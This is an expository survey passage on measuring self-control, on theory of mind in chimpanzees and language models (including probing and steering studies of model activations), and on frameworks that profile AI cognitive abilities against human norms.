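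The questionnaires' advantage may be partly an illusion. People who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because they know how much they drink, in which case the questionnaire indirectly measures their drinking. Any tendency to give flattering answers would also affect both the questionnaires and the reported outcomes.

### How unreliable tests hide a capacity

The poor results for the tasks have a less interesting possible explanation, which is that the tasks are too noisy. This seems odd, because the Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. In one project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, every attempt to reproduce it succeeded. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it, whereas researchers who compare people need a test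 that ranks them in the same order each time. The second kind of reliability is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Suppose each person's score on a test varies randomly between sessions with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and there is no overall change between sessions. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the test's reliability is 900 / (900 + 225), or 0.8. If people are more alike, and their true scores have a standard deviation of only 15 milliseconds, reliability falls to 0.5, although the test is no noisier. An experimenter would prefer the second situation, because an effect is easier to detect when it is similar in everyone.

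Hedge and colleagues had students do several common tasks twice, three weeks apart. In two samples, the delay caused by conflicting words in the Stroop task had reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.66, and the time needed to cancel a movement had reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.49. The reliabilities of the five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire were between 0.70 and 0.91.

Low reliability shrinks correlations, as the psychologist Charles Spearman showed more than a century ago:

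observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

When 150 of Eisenberg and colleagues' participants repeated all the measures within four months, the average reliability was 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. At those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30 between a task and a questionnaire, and as about 0.23 between two tasks. Measurement error could therefore easily make a real capacity look like a collection of barely related skills.

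Spearman's formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement noise. When Hedge and colleagues applied it to two tests of stopping, the correlation between them rose from 0.52 to 0.90. But the correlation between the Stroop delay and the delay in a similar task with arrows rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. Noise had hidden a strong relationship between the stopping tests, but the two delays were only weakly related even after the correction. These corrections are rough because they rely on uncertain estimates of each test's reliability.

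Researchers have since found ways to get more reliable scores. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of these tasks that make people pay more attention to the conflicting information. These versions measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports that a statistical model of how each person's responses arise gave good to excellent reliability for almost all the tasks studied, whereas traditional calculations had suggested poor reliability. These results strengthen the case for using laboratory tasks to compare people, but they don't establish that different tasks measure the same capacity.

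### Two capacities, bad tests or no capacity

Combining many noisy scores reduces the noise, just as an exam with 50 questions is more reliable than an exam with one. Eisenberg and colleagues combined each person's task measures into scores on the five task factors. These scores were stable, with an average correlation of 0.82 between the two sessions, yet they predicted only 1 percent of the variation in people's life outcomes. This is strong evidence that unreliability does not fully explain the weak prediction. It is not conclusive, because the five factors captured only 23 percent of the variation in the task measures, or 68 percent after a correction for noise, so they could have missed a capacity that only a few of the tasks measured well.

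The tasks could also be reliable but bad tests of self-control, because pressing keys for a researcher is so unlike resisting a cigarette. More natural tests would help settle this. If their results matched those of the questionnaires and predicted how people live, the problem would be with the old tasks.

Another possibility is that there are two capacities. Tasks might measure how well people can control themselves for a few minutes when they try, and questionnaires might measure how much self-control they usually show when nobody asks for it. If so, each should predict outcomes that the other does not. The evidence is thin so far, since adding task scores to questionnaire scores improved predictions mainly for income and related milestones. A fair test would take outcomes from medical or bank records, because questionnaires have an advantage when the outcomes are also self-reported. Naomi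 Friedman (one of Miyake's co-authors) and Marie Banich objected that the Stanford group had overstated the advantages of questionnaires. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues replied that the objections did not show questionnaires to be any less reliable than the group had claimed (*Reply to Friedman and Banich*, 2019).

Eisenberg and colleagues lean towards concluding that there is no single capacity for self-regulation. Their best evidence is that different traits predicted different outcomes. Emotional control predicted only mental health, control over eating predicted only obesity, and binge drinking was related to a mixture of attitudes to risk and reward. A general capacity for pursuing long-term goals should have helped with all of these. They suggest that "self-regulation" is a label for many situations that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal. They still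 accept that people have simpler capacities, such as weighing later rewards against earlier ones, so they propose splitting the term. New tests that were reliable, agreed with one another and predicted many independently recorded outcomes would count against this view.

All this evidence concerns differences between people, but people can share a capacity without differing in it. If every adult could stop a movement equally well, scores on tests of stopping would differ only because of noise and skills specific to each test. Factor analysis would yield no stopping factor, even though everyone had the capacity. Hedge and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may measure parts of executive control that vary little from person to person. If so, researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether damage to one brain system impairs stopping but leaves other abilities intact.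 Morris and colleagues used this kind of evidence, which does not depend on differences between individuals, to show that rats need the hippocampus to find a hidden platform.

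## Theory of mind in chimpanzees and language models

Comparing people can show that one word covers two capacities, but not whether another species has either. Psychologists have been asking for almost fifty years whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and since 2023 they have asked the same about language models. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who defined it as attributing mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming them helps to predict behaviour.

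### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simple visual language and watched a lot of television. They showed her four short videos of a man failing to reach bananas that, for example, hung from the ceiling or lay outside his cage. Her trainer paused each video in its last few seconds, gave her two photographs and left the room while she chose. Only one photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the problem in which the man had to take heavy blocks out of a box before he could move it.

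She could not have done this by matching objects, because every scene contained the same ones. But she had often climbed and reached for things herself, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence. Premack and Woodruff therefore showed her people with other problems, such as being locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater. She made only one mistake in 12 trials, even when she had to choose between an intact key, a twisted one and a broken one. She had never lit the heater, but she had watched her trainers do it, so the new problems did not entirely rule out familiar sequences.

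Another possibility was that Sarah chose what she would have done in the man's place. To test this, Premack and Woodruff used two actors, her favourite trainer and a man she did not seem to like. She chose good outcomes for her favourite in all eight trials, but for the other man in only two of eight. In the other six she picked failures and mishaps, such as his falling over the box. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, but they look more like what she wanted to happen than what she expected to happen. This makes her earlier choices harder to interpret as predictions. Premack and Woodruff had little evidence that she attributed knowledge or beliefs, as opposed to goals, to anyone.

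### Seeing, knowing and false belief

The standard test of whether someone can attribute beliefs to others uses a false belief, because we can often predict what a person with true beliefs will do just by knowing the facts. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Children then say where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it.

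Researchers first asked a simpler question about chimpanzees, whether they know what others can see. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. As Call (2001) describes one version, the animals waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one of them from its rival. Low-ranking chimpanzees took significantly more of the hidden pieces than of the pieces both animals could see. They might have been avoiding whichever piece their rival was walking towards, so the experimenters gave them a head start and made them choose before the rival came in, and the preference remained. However, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found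 that the preference appears in some spaces and not in others, perhaps because competition is fiercer in some.

*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) tested whether chimpanzees take account of what a rival has seen in the past. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food, and its rival either watched too or did not. The low-ranking chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if its rival had not watched. From this and other evidence, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but that nobody had shown they understand false beliefs.

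That changed with an experiment that required apes only to watch a video. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In the video, a man watches someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes through a door to fetch a stick, and King Kong runs away before he returns. The man then walks towards a point midway between the haystacks with his stick raised. An ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong. Every ape saw King Kong use both haystacks before leaving, but only some saw a version in which the man witnessed the move between them. Always looking at King Kong's last hiding place would therefore have failed in half the cases. A second experiment used a stone hidden under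 one of two boxes.

The apes tended to look first at the place where the man should have expected to find King Kong or the stone. The effect was modest, and in the haystack experiment it was only a statistical trend. When Krupenye and colleagues repeated that experiment with the same apes, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined results of the two rounds were statistically significant. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports similar evidence from a task in which apes had to help someone.

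### Rules about behaviour

Povinelli and Vonk (2003) set out a deflationary explanation of all these findings in *Chimpanzee minds*. They assumed that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour. For example, a chimpanzee that sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair can recognise a threat display and expect a charge. Now suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves some food alone because its rival has seen it. To work out that the rival has seen the food, the chimpanzee must first notice that the rival was present and facing the food. But if it has learned that animals go after food they have faced, it can predict what the rival will do from this alone, without any idea that the rival sees or knows anything.

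More controls of the same kind would not rule out explanations based on behavioural rules. In one version of the 2001 experiment, researchers replaced the rival that had watched the food being hidden with one that had not. Povinelli and Vonk replied that a chimpanzee need only keep track of which animal had been facing the food. A similar rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, would explain where the apes looked in the King Kong videos.

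Povinelli and Vonk accepted that chimpanzees have abstract internal representations, unlike the stimulus-response theorists Tolman opposed, and disputed only whether some of these are about minds. They also denied that a theory of mind is the simpler explanation, because it requires chimpanzees to have the behavioural categories as well. They suggested that humans inherited the same categories from an ancestor shared with chimpanzees and later evolved a second system for redescribing behaviour in mental terms. If so, human observers would attribute a theory of mind to chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees had one.

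Defenders of theory of mind reply that the rules are made to fit the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tomasello and Call argued that each experiment needs its own rule, while theory of mind covers them all, and Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers complained that the rule account "predicts" findings only after someone has made them. In an experiment described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually rushed to that bucket, but they stayed put for longer if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie lying in the same direction. The person moved identically in both cases, so a rule about the movement alone would wrongly predict the same response. A rule about people and noises would work, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it before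 seeing the result.

This makes theory of mind the more useful hypothesis for designing experiments, but it does not show that chimpanzees lack the rules. An animal that spends its life watching others could have learned many of them.

### The goggles test

To get around this problem, Povinelli and Vonk proposed what researchers call a goggles test, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets, one red and one blue, and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head but not through the red one. She then begs for food from two people wearing the buckets. She has never watched anyone behave with either bucket on their head, so she has no rule to apply. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she is probably using her own experience to work out what that person can see.

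Human infants pass a version of this test. Karg et al. (2015) describe an experiment in which some infants tried on an opaque blindfold and others tried on one they could see through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. Infants who had worn the opaque kind followed her "gaze" less often.

The results for apes are mixed. Karg et al. found that chimpanzees did not use their own experience of masks and visors when they begged from people or followed their gaze. When competing for food, however, they did use their experience of screens. They preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than one that looked the same but that they had seen through before.

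Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a false-belief video. They showed 47 apes a cloth barrier that looked opaque from a distance but was either opaque or see-through up close. All the apes then watched a video in which a man saw an object go under one of two boxes, then hid behind such a barrier while King Kong moved the object and took it away. The man should wrongly expect the object to be under the first box if the barrier was opaque, but should know that both boxes were empty if he could see through it.

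Only 30 apes looked at either box when the man reached out, 13 that knew the barrier as opaque and 17 that knew it as see-through. The two groups did not differ in where they looked first. Over the full six seconds, however, the opaque group looked longer at the first box and the see-through group had no preference, a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.033). Kano and colleagues had planned to use both measures, and point out that looking time has also given steadier results in studies of humans. Still, a positive result on one of two measures with 30 animals is not strong evidence. Dogs do not seem to pass a test of this kind, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

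Kano and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear success would leave one alternative explanation. An ape might learn from its own experience only whether a barrier blocks a line of sight, and then apply the rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line of sight to it. But an ape that follows this rule is using what it learned from its own viewpoint to predict what someone else will do from theirs, which is much of what people mean by understanding that others see. It is less clear that such an ape understands belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have proposed that infants track only where someone last encountered an object, and apes may do the same. This would be enough to pass tests about location, but not tests in which someone mistakes one object for another, which Kano and colleagues recommend trying next.

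### Language models and false-belief stories

Language models can take many of the tests that psychologists wrote for children, because these are short stories with a question at the end. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave several models 40 new false-belief tasks. A model solved a task only if it also answered correctly on matched stories in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children. Meanwhile, Tomer Ullman made small changes to standard stories. In one standard story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and someone who reads the label should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed them on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but was worse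 at recognising a faux pas.

Those models are now long out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind. However, simple changes in how a test is presented can still cause errors, and models sometimes make the same kind of mistake that Ullman found. If a story looks like a false-belief test but the character actually knows the truth, they may answer as if the character's belief were false. Models also do not always act on what they can predict. A model may correctly say what another player in a game believes, then choose a move that ignores that belief. Prompting the model to reason about the other player before it acts can help, which suggests that it had the relevant information but did not use it.

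We would expect the first weakness if models complete familiar sequences, which is the explanation Premack and Woodruff considered for Sarah. This explanation is more plausible for a system that learned by predicting text than it was for her. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that fiction is full of false beliefs, as when Little Red Riding Hood does not know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. A model could learn from such stories that people who leave a room tend to look for things where they left them. This is Povinelli and Vonk's rule in written form, and a model that had learned it would pass the Sally-Anne test.

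The goggles test is hard to adapt, because a model that only processes text has never looked through anything. But researchers can read and change a model's internal states while it takes the test, which they could not do with Sarah.

### Looking inside

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on the activations of the models' attention heads. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a weighted sum of activations. The probes could predict what the character believed and, separately, what was true in the story. This shows that the activations contained the information but not that the models used it, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations along the directions the probes had learned. This changed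 the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions, including kinds that the probes had not been trained on.

Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found similar representations in other models in 2024. Larger models, and those further trained to follow instructions, represented beliefs more accurately. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the representation of what was true stayed fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief changed, even when the rewording should not have mattered. Some errors on altered tests may therefore arise in the representation of the belief, before the model produces an answer.

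Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the steps in more detail in 2025, using a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and one may or may not see what the other does. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. When asked what a character believes is in a container, it uses these markers to look up the right drink. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model creates another marker for this relation and uses it to add the other character's actions to the observer's beliefs. The researchers tested each step by copying activations from one story into another and checking that the answer changed as predicted.

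Such experiments answer part of Povinelli and Vonk's objection. In the experiments they criticised, a chimpanzee could always have been responding to a visible cue, such as where its rival was facing, without any idea of what the rival knew. In a network, researchers can separate the cue from the belief by leaving every word of the story unchanged, altering only the internal record of what a character believes, and checking whether the answer follows the cue or the record. Povinelli and Vonk also allowed that mental states could be the more economical explanation for some possible set of data. This would be so if many different cues, such as leaving the room, wearing a blindfold or hearing a lie, fed into one internal variable that drove many different predictions. Researchers can look for such a variable directly in a network, and the finding that steering carried over to new kinds of question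 is early evidence for one.

The rest of the objection concerns what the variable represents. Prakash and colleagues found a marker for who can see whom. The same circuit could be described as an understanding that seeing leads to believing, or as an implementation of the line-of-sight rule that the goggles test did not rule out. Further experiments would help to choose between these descriptions by testing whether the record also changes correctly when a character is lied to, draws a false conclusion or mistakes one object for another. If it did, "where the character last saw it" would no longer describe it. But looking inside a model turns much of the problem into one of classification, because if a circuit passed only some of these tests, researchers who agreed about every detail of it could still disagree about whether to call it theory of mind.

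The internal studies used short stories and explicit questions, so they don't cover the weakness of current models, which is in acting on beliefs when nobody asks about them. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest changing a model's representations of belief while it plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game that rewards working out what the other players know. They know of no one who has done this.

### Why these disputes stall

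The philosopher Alexandria Boyle, whose work on natural kinds came up in connection with scrub jays, has tried to explain why arguments of this type go on for so long. Boyle finds the same four steps in many of them:

1. Early observations suggest that an animal or machine has a human capacity.
2. Sceptics point to real or possible differences from the human version and conclude that it does not.
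3. Optimists accept the differences but reply that the sceptics are defining the capacity too narrowly.
4. The debate stalls, because it is unclear what would settle it or whether anything important depends on it.

One of her examples is empathy in rats. Rats will free a trapped cagemate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and the researchers who discovered this saw it as a counterpart of human empathy. Sceptics wanted proof that the rats were responding to the cagemate's distress and would move away instead if that relieved it. Optimists can answer that people sometimes hug a distressed person who would rather not be touched, and we still consider the hug empathic.

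Another example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators thought no human would have made its Move 37 in the second game, and many called the move creative. AlphaGo's search through possible continuations supports this description, because it resembles the way people imagine scenarios. Its inability to cope with even minor variants of Go counts against the description, but an optimist can deny that creativity has to extend beyond one game.

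The philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether an argument is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Boyle expects that in arguments like these, some disagreement often will be. Others would drop questions about whole capacities and compare mechanisms instead. Boyle replies that it can be just as hard to agree on whether two mechanisms are the same, much as Francken, Slors and Craver argued about brain imaging. The Llama circuit illustrates this difficulty.

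She proposes treating "do rats have empathy?" as a question about whether the rat's capacity belongs to the same natural kind as ours. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. The oldest view is that its members share an essence, as all gold has atomic number 79. Few categories in biology or psychology have such an essence. Richard Boyd suggested that many of them are clusters of properties held together by a causal mechanism. Chickenpox, for instance, is a rash, a fever and other symptoms that occur together because one virus causes them. Other kinds are historical and depend on shared descent, like the forelimb in Figdor's scheme.

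Boyle adopts a broader account from P. D. Magnus, which allows for all of these. A natural kind is a category that a particular science cannot do without, because no other category would support its predictions and explanations as well. The same word can therefore refer to different kinds in different sciences. Boyle's example is the ABC island bears, a brown-coloured population that arose when polar bears bred with brown bears. A geneticist has reason to count them as polar bears because they can interbreed with polar bears, but an ecologist has reason not to because they do not live as polar bears do. It would be pointless for the two to argue until they noticed that they were classifying bears for different purposes.

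Boyle thinks this happens regularly when researchers compare minds. Those studying disorders of human empathy need a category based on the biology of the human brain, those studying how empathy evolved in our lineage need one based on ancestry, and those studying why it might evolve repeatedly need one based on the pressures that produce it. The same rats could belong to one category and not another. She recommends first asking why each side wants to know.

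She does not claim that this would end every dispute. Researchers in the same science may still disagree because they do not fully understand the human capacity. For example, psychologists once thought insight was a special process for solving problems suddenly, but it may be only the feeling that comes with an easy solution. They could conclude that insight does not exist, split it into several processes, or keep the word for the feeling. Similarly, for theory of mind, Van Duijn and colleagues note that psychologists have not settled whether people understand others by applying a theory, by imagining themselves in the other's place, or both.

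### Which kind is theory of mind?

The dispute over language models has closely followed Boyle's four steps. Kosinski's results suggested that the models had a theory of mind, Ullman's altered stories suggested that it was unlike ours, and defenders could reply that people also make mistakes on unusual questions. Boyle's diagnosis also fits, because researchers have different reasons for asking whether language models have a theory of mind.

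A company that plans to let a model negotiate with customers needs to predict what the model will do. It could predict this better with separate categories for answering questions about beliefs and acting on them than with one category for both, since success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. A developmental psychologist may want to know how much of a child's theory of mind could come from language alone. Models are useful evidence because they learn almost entirely from text, although they need far more language than a child does. The psychologist could reasonably use one term for the capacity in children and in models, at least until differences in how they learn turned out to matter. Models are irrelevant to someone studying how theory of mind evolved in primates, however well the models perform.

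On Boyd's account, we would look for a shared mechanism. In people, theory of mind is supposed to be a cluster of abilities that includes predicting mistakes, detecting lies and cooperating. If one mechanism explains why these abilities go together in people, it is worth asking whether a similar one holds them together in a model. The gap between what models answer and what they do suggests that their cluster is looser. But whether a model's mechanism counts as similar depends on how much detail we include in the description. A detailed biological description excludes Llama, which has no neurons, while a description such as "keeps a record of what each person has seen, separate from what is true" includes it. Boyle holds that the right amount of detail depends on what a science is trying to explain, so on this view we still have to choose a purpose.

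That is also the main weakness of her proposal. She argues that natural kinds are not up to us, because our interests determine only which science we pursue, not which categories succeed in it. Even if she is right, someone must still decide which science's purposes count when a single answer is needed. Suppose a regulator worries that a model might use a theory of mind to manipulate people, and so asks whether it has one. Neither the developmental psychologist's "yes" nor the primatologist's "no" is relevant, because the regulator needs a category that predicts manipulation. The theory of natural kinds does not determine that manipulation is what matters. There is also no mature science of AI behaviour yet whose successes could show which categories are indispensable to it.

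## Lists of cognitive abilities for testing AI

Disputes about theory of mind concern a single capacity, but comparing an AI system with people more generally requires a list of capacities. Most researchers who have written such a list started from psychology. The usual alternative is to report scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks such as maths problems. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85 percent of their attempts. Without knowing how high the bars were, nobody could tell whether the athlete would clear two metres. A measure of the underlying ability should help to predict how a system will do on new tasks.

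### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a list for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what human minds can. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name ten "faculties", eight of which are basic:

- perception: extracting and processing information from the environment
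- generation: producing outputs such as text, speech and movements
- attention: focusing on some information rather than the rest
- learning: acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction
- memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes
- executive functions: planning, inhibition, cognitive flexibility and other abilities that support goal-directed behaviour

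The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several basic faculties. Social cognition includes theory of mind.

Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so, and cite Marr for the distinction. They do not list short-term and long-term memory separately, because they regard these as mechanisms of the human brain that AI systems may not share. This choice is debatable, since psychologists used the term "short-term memory" for decades without knowing the mechanism. It is also hard to ignore how a system works once it has tools. A system that answers a history question by searching the internet accomplishes much the same as a person who remembers the answer, but Burnell and colleagues accept that the test would no longer measure memory. They recommend that people taking the same test at least have the same tools.

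The protocol has three stages. Researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that the answers cannot be in its training data. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might show, for example, that a system reasons better than 95 percent of people but learns worse than most of them.

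Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. Some systems can already generate images directly or perceive with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The list includes one ability that is not strictly human, "text perception". The team added it as a separate form of perception because language models receive tokens directly, whereas people take in text through their eyes or fingertips.

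The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a real one since. One obstacle is a shortage of tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition). *Gubernaut* (2026) uses the ten faculties instead to classify what changes when developers add a component to an AI agent. The closest thing to a result comes from a separate test, *AwarenessBench* (2026). The best language model outperformed all three groups of people on nine of 13 cognitive functions, but models were markedly weaker in metacognition and self-awareness than in social awareness.

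### Three places for working memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had earlier based a list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory from about a century of factor analyses of test scores. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them and, in most versions, general intelligence at the top. Hendrycks's team derived ten domains from the broad abilities and weighted each at 10 percent, so that a system matching a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100 percent. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), both now out of date, scored 27 and 57 percent respectively. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but neither model got any for storing new long-term memories.

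Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, divide cognition into 14 domains and 91 subskills. They arrange the domains in three layers by how early they develop in people and which ones support others. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom; language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind are in the middle; and abilities such as planning, creativity and moral reasoning are at the top. The team does not claim that language models acquire abilities in this order, and has not tested whether the lower layers support the higher ones in a model. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the team's starting point is that models can do well at advanced reasoning while making mistakes in counting.

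The three teams treat working memory differently:

| List | Position of working memory | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | One of the executive functions | Manipulating information internally to serve a goal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A domain of its own | Maintaining, manipulating and updating text, sounds and images |
| Fang and colleagues | A subskill of memory | Temporarily maintaining and manipulating information |

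This matters when a model can do one part of a task but not another. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted a standard test in which people open boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each time they find it, the token moves to a box that has not held it before, so they have to remember where they have looked. The language models received a full record of their earlier moves with each turn, so they only had to use the information, not remember it.

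Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it. Several models scored near zero on the hardest version with pictures, even with the record. Haznitrama's team concludes that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The models may instead have misread the pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, and the weaker models often chose boxes that did not exist. The stronger models, however, more often reopened boxes they could have ruled out.

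Under the DeepMind definition, the second kind of mistake is a failure of working memory. Under the other two definitions, the test covers only half of the ability. A report that a model has "poor working memory" could therefore mean different things, depending on which list the report uses.

### Do human abilities go together in models?

CHC theory groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. Language models that do well on one test in a group might not do well on the others. Researchers can check this by running a factor analysis on benchmark scores, with models in place of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive, since factor analysis finds shared patterns in scores whatever produced them.

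Ryan Burnell, later the first author of the DeepMind framework, led the first such study in 2023. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Burnell's team analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the team had expected with so few models. The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in the model, so it may have partly measured size.

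In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested the human grouping directly on 591 models. They assigned benchmarks to CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor that affected every benchmark and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor explained about 66 percent of the variation in scores.

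More recent analyses also tend to find one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The figure for people is usually between 40 and 60 percent, so benchmark scores correlate more strongly in models than test scores do in humans.

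That does not show that models have a single general ability. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, which produces strong correlations between abilities across any collection of models from different years. Top speed and radio quality would be correlated across a century of cars for the same reason. The correlations may also arise because developers train their models on much the same text and try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

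Krakauer sees signs that the abilities have become less correlated across models. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64 percent among models released from September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish how many factors there are.

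Kearns tried to separate ability from model size, using scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common. Kearns then treated size as a cause of ability and let scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. This produced three sizeable factors, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns interprets the original dominant factor as largely a stand-in for size. However, adding only the curve produced almost the same three factors, so much of the apparent general ability may have come from fitting straight lines to scores that level off at the top and bottom.

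The factors help predict scores on tasks that were not used to estimate them. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, against 3.56 for predictions based on size alone. A rival method, which summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error, had an error of 1.47, but its difference from Kearns's method was not statistically significant. The estimated abilities therefore contain information that size does not, though the two ways of deriving them worked about equally well. Kearns tested the predictions only on benchmark tasks, not on performance at work.

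Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and if every model scored zero, there would be no variation to analyse. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with the "jagged" profiles that Hendrycks's team describes, in which a system is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others.

### Specifying an ability before testing it

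If scores on a reasoning benchmark correlate with scores on everything else, it is difficult to show that the benchmark measures reasoning in particular. Freiesleben argues that researchers should therefore write down a nomological network before they write any test questions. A network for reasoning would set out which narrow tasks belong to it, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or judging a logical argument, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In the human network, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

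They would then build a test for each task, check that independent tests of the same task agree, and compare the correlations across models with the network. This is easier with models than with people, because the same model can take hundreds of tests. *CogBattery* (2026) similarly treats agreement between tasks and construct validity as needing separate evidence.

Freiesleben recommends starting with CHC theory because people who hear that a model can reason assume it also has the related abilities of a good human reasoner. A technical definition that ignored these relations would mislead them. If the correlations between benchmark scores do not match the theory, researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI benchmark design is much less mature than psychological test design. If the benchmarks are not at fault, researchers should revise the assumed relations between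 abilities, which also changes what they mean by "reasoning".

By this reasoning, Ilić and Gignac's result is only weak evidence against the human grouping, because they had to assign existing benchmarks to abilities that the benchmarks' designers had not tried to separate. But researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could keep the human list whatever the results. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which tests are good enough for a mismatch to count against the list.

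### Giving a fair test

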